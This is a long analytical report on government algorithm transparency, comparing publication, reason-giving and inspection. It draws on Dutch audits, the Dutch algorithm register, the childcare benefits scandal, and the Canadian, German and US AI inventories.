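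Pasquale, too, doubts that disclosure is enough when companies can overwhelm investigators with documents or make their products too complex to follow. He suggests that some transactions too complicated to explain to outsiders should perhaps be illegal. He wants independent reviewers to be able to understand the decisions of important financial and communications systems soon, with a public record to follow over years or decades.

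## The case for reasons and inspection over publication

Other writers focus mainly on reviewers like Pasquale's. They doubt that publishing a list of an organisation's systems, or the systems' code, achieves much without such reviewers. Their argument has three premises. First, information changes nothing unless someone able to judge it examines it. Second, an organisation should have to justify its system, not just release facts about it. Third, whoever judges the justification needs access to the system and the power to act on what they find. No single writer defends all three premises, and the writers disagree about how much the public should see.

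### Readers who can judge

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the common assumption that people who can see a system can understand and govern it, and they describe ten limits of transparency. They would rather look across a system, at the people and other machines connected to it, than only inside it. In the city that scores benefit claims, this would include watching how staff check a flagged claim.

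Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question it. Their fieldwork covered eight cases in government and industry over two and a half years. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions, which its developers made open source so that anyone could explore it. The developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people became less inclined to dispute the model's results once it was open. If so, publication made the model more credible even though few people checked it.

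This is the developers' impression, not a measurement, and the model did not make decisions about individuals. Someone who has lost a benefit has a much better reason to look. But they may not understand what they find, since even insiders can struggle. A developer of Pensim2, a British government pensions model, told the researchers they had "no idea" how some of its parameters had been developed.

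Experts can also be too familiar with a type of model to question it. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, was well qualified to do so because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman point out that this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type of model was the right one.

The premise is therefore a sound warning that publication is not enough. But publication can still help oversight even if few people read it, because a single competent journalist or academic who finds an error can tell everyone else.

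### Reasons, and who writes them

*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of openness. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public see what officials are doing, such as through open meetings and access to records. "Reasoned transparency" requires officials to explain why they acted, based on the evidence and the purposes the law allows. It covers both individual decisions and the choice to use an algorithm. It also requires some fishbowl transparency, since officials cannot justify an action without revealing what they did and the facts they relied on.

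Coglianese and Lehr argue that American agencies can meet their legal duties to give reasons even when they use a machine-learning model that nobody can explain intuitively. A person challenging a decision should get the data the agency holds about them, the model's error rate on test cases, and evidence that the program ran correctly. To defend the system as a whole, the agency should reveal what the model predicts and optimises for, justify the trade-offs, and show that the model works as intended. Little of this is likely to be a trade secret. If some of it is, a judge can examine it privately, or independent experts can review it under a non-disclosure agreement.

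A duty to justify the system would require the city to defend withholding payment from everyone it flags when only 13% of the flags are right. Publishing a list or a file of code would not require that defense, and no amount of technical detail about the model would provide it.

However, Coglianese and Lehr ask what would satisfy American law, which requires less than it would take to expose a harmful system. The city could send a claimant their own data, report the 13% and prove that the program ran as designed, and the gap between the groups would stay hidden. American judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical matters. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), Alaska challenged a federal forecast that the beluga whales of Cook Inlet would decline. The court noted that the agency had run more than 10,000 trials of its model and that independent scientists had reviewed it, and accepted the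 forecast without asking for the underlying data or examining why the model performed well. Coglianese and Lehr take the case as a sign that agencies' algorithms will survive in court. If they are right, outsiders will find it hard to stop one by suing.

The duty also has a gap in decisions about whom to investigate, where governments use many of their algorithms. The US Supreme Court has held that agencies don't have to explain in court why they investigate some people and not others. If a federal agency picks someone for a fraud check, that person may have no way to make it justify the choice.

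A more basic problem, which Busuioc, Curtin and Almada raise in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022), is that the organisation under scrutiny writes the reasons. They contrast disclosure, where outsiders see the records, with communication, where an organisation describes what it keeps hidden. The European Central Bank, for example, resisted giving access to raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring information for the public to understand.

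An organisation can mislead people this way without lying. In the rule-based version of the city's system, a claimant with both a recent change of address and a varying income has just enough points to be flagged. The city could truthfully tell this person, "We would not have selected you if your income had been steady," or "We would not have selected you if you had not recently moved." If the city always mentioned income, it would hide the role of address changes, the factor that falls mostly on group A.

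Learned models give the organisation even more choice, because different explanation techniques can pick out different factors for the same decision. Busuioc and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's owner can manipulate explanations to hide bias from outside auditors. They conclude that disclosure is still necessary but not sufficient, because journalists, academics and campaign groups need something to check the explanations against. Coglianese and Lehr are more willing to leave that check to judges and reviewers. The two groups disagree largely about whether official reviewers will look hard enough.

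### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, tested what official inspectors can find. The government had no framework of basic requirements for algorithms, so in 2021 the court consulted many government organisations and drew one up. It then chose nine algorithms in use at nine different organisations. It looked for those with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included simple and complex ones from different areas of government.

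The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reported that three met all the requirements and six did not.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
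| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national has already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Could not verify the results itself |
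| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses get Covid support | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The identity office had also outsourced its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what, and had not assessed the consequences for data protection.

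Publication would probably not have revealed much of this. The identity office did not know how accurate its photograph checks were, so it could not have written a reliable register entry about their accuracy. The source code would not have shown that an agreement with a supplier was missing. The finding also weakens the case for relying on reasons alone, since an organisation cannot justify what it does not understand. The Court's 2021 report, which Busuioc and colleagues quote, had already found that ministries with outsourced algorithms knew little about them and referred questions about quality to the supplier.

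The audit showed poor control more clearly than it showed harm. The Court warned that the photograph algorithm could lead to discrimination, but did not say that it had. The police had not checked their forecasts for bias, so it is unclear whether they were biased. The Court also picked high-risk systems, so its result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The Netherlands Court of Audit makes recommendations to ministers and parliament. It recommended recording agreements with suppliers and monitoring compliance, controlling access to algorithms and data, and checking regularly for bias. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to report to parliament before the summer. But the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to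 conflict with what the state secretary intended. It urged the responsible minister to ask both to address the risks. Even after the Court had found and published the faults, two of the organisations with the most serious ones still seemed reluctant to act.

The Court did not assume that switching a system off was safe. It noted that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

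### A standard test for discrimination

The Court had to write its own requirements before it could inspect anything. *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a draft framework law on testing algorithms by the Dutch members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, would require every public body to apply a common test. It covers risk profiling, in which a government estimates who is likely to break a rule or decides whom to check. A public body would have to examine whether using a profile is suitable, necessary and proportionate, and measure statistically whether it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The measurement matters because a profile that doesn't use ethnicity or nationality can still discriminate through a combination of postcode, income and family composition.

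The body would have to publish the results in the national algorithm register, state which characteristics it had tested, and mention the results in its letters to citizens. The bill therefore combines inspection with publication.

Six Dijkstra and Kathmann want to close a gap in the EU AI Act, which does not cover profiling systems whose rules were written entirely by people. Of 273 high-impact algorithms that 14 Dutch ministries identified, only 13 count as high-risk AI systems under the Act. They also cite a 2024 evaluation that found the Dutch data protection authority was reluctant to say what the law required in specific cases. A standard test would give both the regulator and the organisations something definite to apply.

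The two members drafted the bill after September 2025 and put it out for public consultation. It had not become law by the end of June 2026, when TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) noted that no specific legislation covered profiling algorithms outside the AI Act. As a framework law, the bill would leave many details to later regulations.

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, was writing about a voluntary alternative that it had helped to develop. NEN, the national standards body, had just published this as a technical agreement called NTA 8047, which 35 organisations had worked on for more than a year. The 65-page document is a checklist covering an algorithm's purpose, data, testing, monitoring and accountability. According to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026), the interior ministry wants to run pilots to see how the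 agreement works in practice and which organisations need to start using it.

One minimum requirement is a check for demographic parity, which compares a group's share of the population with its share of the people the algorithm selects. If 10% of the population has a migration background, about 10% of those selected should too. A large difference does not prove discrimination, but the organisation must justify it or change its approach. In the city's case, group A makes up 50% of claimants and 70% of flags, so the city would have to justify the difference or change its approach.

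The check can also miss problems. If the city flagged 500 people in each group, it would pass even if its flags were still right only half as often in group A. The result also depends heavily on which population the city uses for comparison, since group A's share of benefit claimants may be very different from its share of residents.

TNO's Cor Veenman says the agreement "does not act as a referee". An organisation applies the checklist to itself and decides what to do about the result. This meets the demand for someone able to judge the system only if the organisation's own staff are willing to judge it harshly, and it gives outsiders no power.

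### When the inspectors fail

An inspector can be weak or slow, or come to serve those it inspects. If it also works in secret, the public has to trust the inspector instead of the agency, and may be no better informed than before. The Dutch evidence supports some of these concerns. The Court of Audit could not make the police change their system, and at nine algorithms a year it would need more than 140 years to examine the 1,300 or so in the national register.

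Busuioc and colleagues found a similar danger in the draft AI Act. Enforcement authorities could demand a high-risk system's training data and, with a reasoned request, its source code. But they would have to keep what they learned confidential, and they would depend heavily on companies to report their own failures. For systems used in policing and migration, only staff with security clearance could see the documents, and the authority would have to consult the body using the system before disclosing anything.

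The final Act gives these authorities another source of information by letting people complain to them. The Act still protects trade secrets, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes companies' secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcement. *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) examines "qualified transparency", whose supporters accept this kind of confidentiality so that an oversight body can see more than the public can.

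Defenders of inspection reply that an inspector can keep the code secret and still publish its findings. The Court of Audit named all nine organisations, said which had failed and why, and sent its report to both houses of parliament on the day of publication. Its finding that the police did not check for bias gave journalists and members of parliament a precise question to put to the police a year later, without helping criminals or competitors. Publication also exposes the inspector to criticism, because if one of the three approved systems turned out to discriminate, the public would know who had approved it.

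This works only if the findings are detailed enough to check. If a regulator announced only that the city's system had passed a fairness test, it might have used the more flattering measure, so readers would need to know which measure it used and the underlying numbers. They would also need to know what the inspector had not examined. The Court chose its nine algorithms partly from an analysis it had made the year before, and anyone who thought it had missed a worse one would have needed a list of the algorithms it left out.

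## Do registers list the systems that do harm?

Anyone who suspects that the Court passed over a worse algorithm can look for it in the Dutch national register, the Algorithm Register. The register is meant to make government algorithms easier to find, so that citizens, organisations and the media can check whether officials follow the law. This works only if the register includes the harmful systems, and those are the ones an organisation has the most reason to leave out.

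### The first eight entries

*Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) examined the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers in the year after their launch, when they still had only eight entries between them. Helsinki's five were mostly about chatbots. None of the eight covered welfare or law enforcement, the areas where researchers have most often found discriminatory algorithms. Amsterdam's holiday-rental algorithm, which estimated how likely people were to be letting their homes illegally, came closest.

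Amsterdam also took two entries off its register's homepage between January and August 2021. One described an experiment that monitored whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. That entry's page was still online, but readers could no longer find it from the homepage. Cath and Jansen could not tell why the city had removed the entries, though it may have ended the experiment. The city could avoid this doubt by keeping old entries in the register and stating when and why each system stopped.

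Residents want to know which systems are watching a street, but even a complete city register would leave out many of them, because it covers only the systems of the bodies that contribute to it. Amsterdam listed the automated parking checks it ran, but not the scanning vehicles that companies drove through the same streets. It listed the distance monitor, but not the police's trials of facial recognition in the same places. Cath and Jansen also doubted that the government would ever have listed SyRI, a secretive system for detecting welfare fraud that a Dutch court stopped in 2020.

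They called the registers a laudable first step and found Amsterdam's officials frank about the limits. But they worried that a short list of harmless systems would make AI in government look harmless. They did not measure this effect, and eight entries in the first year are weak evidence about what a register will become. Their prediction that sensitive systems were unlikely to appear has proved too pessimistic, since Dutch public bodies have now listed dozens of systems that they themselves class as high-risk.

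Selective listing can mislead readers even when every entry is true. Suppose a government runs 100 systems, ten of them harmful, and registers 60% of the harmless ones but only 20% of the harmful ones. The register will list 56 systems, of which two (about 4%) are harmful, while eight of the 44 unlisted systems (18%) are harmful. A journalist who checked every entry would conclude that harm was rare, but would have found it more often by checking the unlisted systems.

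### How the childcare benefits scandal came to light

The Dutch national register was a response to a scandal that outsiders had exposed without a register. The tax office wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and demanded that they repay the money, which left many of them deeply in debt. The office relied partly on automated systems, one of which scored applications for risk and for years treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

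The first warnings came from the parents. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Eindhoven, took up the cases of families whose payments had suddenly stopped. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how the tax office had treated them. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for answers, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents. The data protection authority investigated the tax office's use of nationality and in 2020 found it discriminatory.

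Parents knew that they had lost their benefit years before the public knew how software had helped to select them. An early register entry might have shortened that gap. If González Pérez had read in 2014 that the tax office scored applications for risk, she could have asked what went into the score. But the tax office later gave parents files with page after page blacked out, so it probably would not have disclosed the role of nationality in a public entry.

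### From 675 entries to 1,450

The government launched the register in 2022, partly because parliament had passed a motion asking for one, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the interior ministry. Using the register was voluntary, and by 2023 many algorithms were missing from it, according to a motion before the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house. That July the ministries agreed to update the register in 2025 so that it included at least their high-risk algorithms, as the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport (2024), the health ministry, later reminded parliament.

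The register grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Officials gave the town of Waalwijk a cake for being the hundredth organisation to publish, and Digital Government, the government's news site on digital policy, announced that the thousandth entry had come from the Copyright Monitoring Board. But in these totals, an algorithm for supervising copyright counts the same as one for finding benefit fraud.

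The register had 513 member organisations in June 2026, but many had published nothing. The dashboard's lists of local and regional bodies show the following.

| Type of public body | Number in the country | With at least one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Municipalities | 342 | About 195 |
| Provinces | 12 | 11 |
| Environmental services | 28 | 15 |
| Safety regions (fire and disaster response) | 25 | 6 |
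| Public health regions | 25 | 2 |

Nearly 90 member municipalities had no entries, including the cities of Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has observed that smaller organisations more often lag behind on transparency because they have less capacity. But size does not fully explain the differences, since Asten, a small municipality near Eindhoven, had 13 entries and the city of Breda had two.

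Asten may have listed more algorithms than Breda only because it was more thorough or counted small tools that Breda ignored, so these figures do not show that it uses more. The blanks are even harder to interpret, because a public body with no entries may have no algorithms, may not have looked for them, or may prefer not to mention them. Requiring every member to either list its systems or declare that it had searched and found none could separate these cases.

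The organisations classify their own entries. In June 2026 they had classed 41 as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful" algorithms and 757 as other algorithms. The register therefore includes systems that can affect people's lives, but the organisations consider more than half of its entries less important.

### Counting what is missing

Measuring how much a register leaves out requires a second list, compiled in some other way. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit made one by asking 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They named 433, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register.

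This figure needs care because many of the 433 systems were not in regular use. Organisations were still experimenting with 167 and had ended another 141. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 120 were in regular use. Even if all the registered systems were among those 120, organisations would have registered fewer than one in five of them.

Many of the others probably mattered little to the public. About two-thirds of the 433 mainly improved internal work, for example by turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. The remaining 145 or so might have affected people directly. Even if every registered system were among these, the register would have covered only about 15% of them. Both calculations give high estimates of the register's coverage. The Court also relied on what organisations told it, so its list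 would omit any systems they forgot or concealed.

Two months later, the Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, gave an even lower estimate. It estimated that after two years the register contained 2% of the government's impactful algorithms, and that ministries had supplied 4% of the entries. The 2% is less reliable than the Court's count because it depends on an estimate of how many such algorithms exist. Both figures also predate the register's growth in 2025 and 2026.

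The Court found a reason to expect that the missing systems would not be a random sample. EU law places extra conditions on high-risk systems, which gives organisations an incentive to classify theirs as low risk, and they had put most of them in the "minimal risk" class. Ministries have promised to list their high-risk systems first, so classifying a system as low risk also makes its registration less urgent.

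The Court reported an incentive but did not show that officials had misclassified particular systems. Still, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities of more than half their systems against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they also did not know whether the systems met expectations. An organisation that has not examined a system's risks has little basis for calling them minimal.

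### Software bought from suppliers

Some systems are missing because nobody in the organisation is responsible for listing them. In October 2026 the government published two studies by its internal auditor, the Auditdienst Rijk, which the interior ministry had commissioned. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that one study examined 37 register entries from ten central government organisations. Five of the ten had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two described this as a blind spot.

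It was not always clear whether the developer of an algorithm or the organisation using it had to register it. If each leaves this to the other, the algorithm is never registered. Gemeente.nu, a news site for local government, points out that this matters especially to municipalities, which often buy their software. The auditor advised the ministry to issue clear guidelines.

This is a serious gap for anyone trying to find harmful systems, because an error in a supplier's product can affect people everywhere it is used. Suppose 40 municipalities buy the same tool for ranking benefit claims and only three register it. A campaign group that finds a fault in one of the three could use the register to warn the other two, but it would not know which other municipalities use the tool. If the supplier also had to publish a list of its public-sector customers, the group could find the remaining 37.

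The auditor sampled only existing entries, so the sample could not show how many systems were missing. It did show that a registered system can still be hard to discover. Outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. Organisations had almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but had left the impact assessment field empty in two-thirds of cases. For example, the Algorithm Register's entry on the banks that buy and promote Dutch government bonds classes the algorithm as impactful, but its impact assessment field was empty.

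The auditor's other study weakens the government's case for keeping registration voluntary. In September 2025 Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible, told parliament that a legal duty to register was not yet appropriate. Van Marum expected better results from an improved version of the Algorithm Framework, which sets requirements for using algorithms responsibly. Independent auditors could then check each organisation against the new version. A year later the auditor found that six of the eight organisations it studied had been largely unaware of the framework. Staff who built and managed algorithms found it too complex. The framework also focused on AI and gave less attention to other algorithms, such as those that automatically select people for checks.

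### An unlisted algorithm at the benefits agency

In December 2026 de Volkskrant reported that the Dutch benefits agency, which is responsible for the childcare benefit involved in the scandal, was still using a seriously flawed algorithm that it had never registered (summarised in Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme*, 2026). Since 2022 the agency had used the algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it could offer them a personal adviser to help them report changes in salary or living situation on time. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the algorithm had identified most of them.

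The agency meant the algorithm to prevent debts, and it may well have done so. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that the information parents shared could be used for other purposes, such as supervision or fighting fraud. Advisers made notes of their conversations, and colleagues who looked for misuse could read them. The Court could establish that the safeguards were poor without showing that anyone had suffered from this.

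The Court's inspection exposed the flaws, and the newspaper reported that they had persisted. The register helped only because the algorithm was missing from it, which gave the newspaper a second failing to report. This supports the earlier argument that omissions can embarrass an organisation, but embarrassment had achieved little here. About 19 months after the Court's report, the algorithm was still in use and unregistered.

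Inspectors also recently found problems at the tax office that a register would probably have missed. *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that the data protection authority examined twelve aspects of how the office handled personal data, and that the office fell short on ten. The office was doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. It also could not show that people played a meaningful part in decisions involving algorithms, which a register entry promising human review would not have revealed.

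### What registration does to the officials

Floridi and Amsterdam's Ger Baron expected registers to improve how officials behave, regardless of who reads them. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that fill in the register, and others for watchdogs and oversight authorities that might use it. Nieuwenhuizen found that the organisations disclosed information selectively and that the watchdogs and authorities did not find the registers useful, but that registration could also have a disciplining effect on the organisations. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that the registers were a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

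Registration might impose this discipline because, to complete an entry, an official has to find out who is responsible for the system, what it is for and whether anyone has assessed its effects. In an interview with Digital Government, an interior ministry official called registration "just the starting point" for a discussion of safeguards and risks, including whether to stop using some systems. Amsterdam reached a similar view early on and in 2020 developed tools for assessing whether it could use an algorithm responsibly.

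There is less evidence for the effect than for the gaps. Nieuwenhuizen describes the effect as potential, and the auditor's later findings suggest that it is often weak. Officials left the field on a system's impact blank two-thirds of the time, which they would have less reason to do if filling in the form made them assess that impact. The auditor also found that where organisations had to weigh up the case for an algorithm on the form, they listed almost only advantages. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare organisations before and after they registered their systems, and count how many systems they changed or abandoned.

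The watchdogs' low opinion of the register may also be out of date, because it has more than doubled in size since Nieuwenhuizen's study appeared. At least one group, the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, has found a use for it. Its report *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) draws on the register and other public documents to examine whether the ten largest municipalities followed data protection law. A register can save such researchers weeks of requests, as long as they do not treat it as complete.

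Organisations can choose what to put in an entry as well as which systems to list. Staff at the Dutch competition authority told Digital Government that they describe some of their algorithms only in broad terms, because companies that knew the details could undermine the authority's oversight. They said they did not withhold anything the public should know, though the authority sets the criteria for that itself.

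### Compulsory registration

Britain, New York and the European Union have all tried to make organisations list their systems. In February 2024 the British government made its recording standard mandatory for central government departments, but as a policy without penalties. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. The Public Law Project's unofficial list had reached 55 tools by 2025. The comparison is rough, because the two lists cover different bodies and departments may leave out some tools for reasons such as national security. Even so, an outside charity should not be able to find more tools than the official list contains.

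In 2018 New York City set up a task force to recommend how to oversee the automated systems its agencies used, but the agencies never gave the task force a full list of them. Cath and Jansen cite a news report in which one member called the task force "a waste". Its experience suggests that overseers need the power to compel answers just to find out which systems exist. A 2022 city law later required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

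The EU AI Act goes further than the British policy. Article 26 bars public bodies from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, which would give them a much stronger incentive to register systems than embarrassment does. But the EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027. A related duty, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it, starts the same month. Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority has told organisations to start preparing for it now.

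The EU duty will apply to only a small part of the Dutch register, because fewer than 3% of its entries are in the high-risk category. Organisations will also have more incentive to classify systems as low risk once the law requires them to register high-risk ones. Regulators will therefore need to check the systems that organisations say are exempt as well as those they list.

The database's closed section for policing and migration could also keep many AI systems out of public view. When the Court of Audit counted AI systems in 2024, the Dutch police used 23, more than any other organisation it asked. Any of these that the Act classes as high-risk law enforcement systems will be registered in the closed section.

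## Do register entries say what an overseer needs to know?

A public register can help an outsider discover a system, but an entry needs more detail to help with detection, proof and remedy. For the city whose software flags 14% of benefit claimants in group A and 6% in group B, the entry would need to give the flags and confirmed errors for each group, describe the data and test results, and tell claimants how to appeal.

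### What governments ask agencies to disclose

Most countries do not require public bodies to disclose any of this. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025 and found that 18%, or about 24, require disclosure of government systems. Some kind of policy on making AI transparent existed in 58%, so many governments have called for openness about AI without requiring disclosure of their own systems.

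The 18% is a count of requirements and doesn't measure the quality of the resulting entries. Colombia has one of the fuller requirements. A directive of September 2025 requires public bodies to publish at least a system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it, and more for high-impact systems. It also provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation, so it covers both how AI is used and how it works.

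Register templates rarely include the questions an overseer needs answered after learning that a system exists. Das and Guha compared registers covering 72 countries and sorted the questions into 23 topics. Only the American inventory covered appeals. Only the American and Dutch templates covered risks, and only the American and French ones covered whether an outsider had evaluated the system.

A longer template can yield more information even when agencies leave much of it blank. The American template covered 21 of the 23 topics, but its average completion rate was 54.9%, the lowest of any register. Argentina's covered five topics, and agencies completed all of them. An American entry with 55% of its topics filled in still covers 11 or 12, more than twice as many as a complete Argentine entry. A reader can also see from an empty box that the agency had the chance to answer and did not, but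 can't tell whether the agency has an answer on a topic the template omits.

The Canadian government released its first register in November 2025, and the register had no questions on risks or appeals. *Bureaucratic Silences* examines all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal departments and agencies. In 24.4% of them, the agency did not specify what data the system used. Agencies usually described what the software could do and how much work it would save, but rarely explained how staff learned to use it, when staff could overrule it or how it might go wrong. For example, the entry for a system that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers relies on the phrase "when certain criteria are met" and does not discuss the poor images or new kinds of fraud that could mislead the software.

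The study classes 86% of the systems as internal, and many of these are tools, such as chatbots that search office documents, whose output nobody outside would need to appeal. But officials can use an internal system to make decisions about the public. The border agency, for example, uses a search tool called SSAName3 to help flag high-risk travellers and goods. According to the register, the tool uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. A traveller could learn from the entry that the agency searches a great deal of data, but not how often the tool matches the wrong person.

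The study covers only what Canadian departments wrote in the register, so these gaps do not show that the departments failed to train staff or assess risks. Canada also requires separate impact assessments. The government plans to replace this first version of the register by the end of 2026.

Germany has no federal AI register, so Peljto and colleagues audited the two nearest substitutes. They turned a proposal for a national register into a checklist and marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible for an outsider to check. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, an online catalogue of AI in the federal administration, described 115 active systems in May 2026. It had fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system the auditors analysed, with no explanation. Agencies gave a risk class but not the assessment behind it. The Plattform Lernende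 Systeme, which listed 1,305 AI projects, had no risk classes. Neither platform had a way for readers to report a problem with a particular entry.

The audit's scores are too harsh on the second platform, which exists to promote research and industry, not to open government to scrutiny. Peljto and colleagues also acknowledge that the checklist gives a missing logo the same weight as missing findings on fundamental rights. The empty assessment fields are therefore better evidence than the overall scores.

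### Three years of the American inventory

The American government asks its agencies more questions about their AI than any other government does, so its inventory is the best place to see how agencies answer. Each entry describes one use of AI by one agency. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The inventory grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then to 3,611. The number of fields in each entry rose from 10 to 62, then fell to 36.

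Before comparing entries, the researchers had to work out which ones described the same system. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, the other two used different formats, and agencies often changed a system's name. The researchers first linked entries with identical numbers or titles, or where one title began with the other. Software then scored the remaining pairs by the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices, and proposed the best match for each. One researcher reviewed the likely pairs by hand. They treated "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system, but a climate change assessment tool and an asset assessment tool as different systems.

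This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers could follow only 150 systems through all three years. Readers cannot tell whether an agency abandoned an unmatched system, renamed it or merged it with another. Agencies could easily prevent some of this confusion. When the Department of Homeland Security merged two entries on network monitoring, it published their old numbers alongside the new one (DHS, 2024).

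Some information disappeared because the government changed its questions. In 2024 it asked agencies whether a system could act without direct human involvement, how they told people they were using AI, and whether people could choose a human instead. It also asked what agencies had done to find and reduce differences in performance between demographic groups, the closest it came to asking about a gap like the one between the city's groups A and B. It dropped all four questions in 2025. It also moved common commercial assistants such as Microsoft Copilot to a separate list that doesn't describe individual uses.

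When the government reworded its question about who had developed a system, the share of blank answers also fell, from about one in five to under 3%. It also added a useful question about training for the staff who operate high-impact systems. But fixed choices made some answers less precise. In 2023 some agencies wrote that they used convolutional neural networks, a type of model often used for images, while in 2025 they had to pick a broad label such as "computer vision".

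Agencies were not asked, in either the long template or the shorter one, how many people a system affected or how often it was wrong. The closest question, in 2024, was whether documentation such as performance figures was available for review within the agency. Agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries. An agency could volunteer an error rate when describing a system's risks, but it could also answer every question honestly without giving one. The city could likewise answer honestly without disclosing the 14% and the 6%.

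### Leaving the high-impact class

Each agency decides whether its own systems are "high-impact", meaning that their output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In 2025 agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for high-impact systems already in use. Das and colleagues call this gating, because the classification determines what an agency has to publish.

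In 2024, agencies classed 272 of the matched systems as affecting rights or safety. By 2025 they no longer classed 44 of these, about one in six, as high-impact. For 16 of the 44, they said they had presumed a high impact but decided otherwise, which required a written reason. They moved the other 28 straight to the ordinary class, which required no reason, and gave none for 18 of them. Some of the 44 decisions may have been correct, but an outsider could not check the ones that came without a reason.

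The written reasons for deciding that a system was not high-impact were often little better. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries that were presumed high-impact but judged not to be, and that sentence only restated the official definition in the negative. One of these entries was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records about people. The department classed it as affecting rights in 2024 but not in the later register, though it described the outputs in identical words both times. In 2024 the department left the question about an impact assessment blank, and after the reclassification it no longer had to answer.

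Readers can sometimes catch a doubtful classification by comparing entries. PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk that someone will reoffend, had two entries in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. This disagreement gives a journalist or a member of Congress a specific question to ask the Bureau, though it does not prove that PATTERN harms anyone.

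Even when agencies kept a system in the high-impact class, they did not always answer the question about its potential impacts. They left it blank in 102 entries, or 44.9% of those for high-impact systems in use. Most of these entries, 94, came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to news reports cited by Das and colleagues, the department later completed its answers on managing risk for most systems and moved the rest into classes where it did not need to answer.

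A completed box can also be uninformative. For many Justice Department systems, the answer to every question about safeguards was that the person responsible had relied on the department's governance practices. Other agencies were more candid. DHS, for example, acknowledged that bias in its Passenger Security Assessment Model could lead it to single out certain types of travellers. A researcher could use that admission to decide what to test, but DHS did not say who reviews a flagged traveller.

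The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed DHS's inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the entries gave little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. An auditor who checks entries against the template will miss this gap, because the template does not require performance figures.

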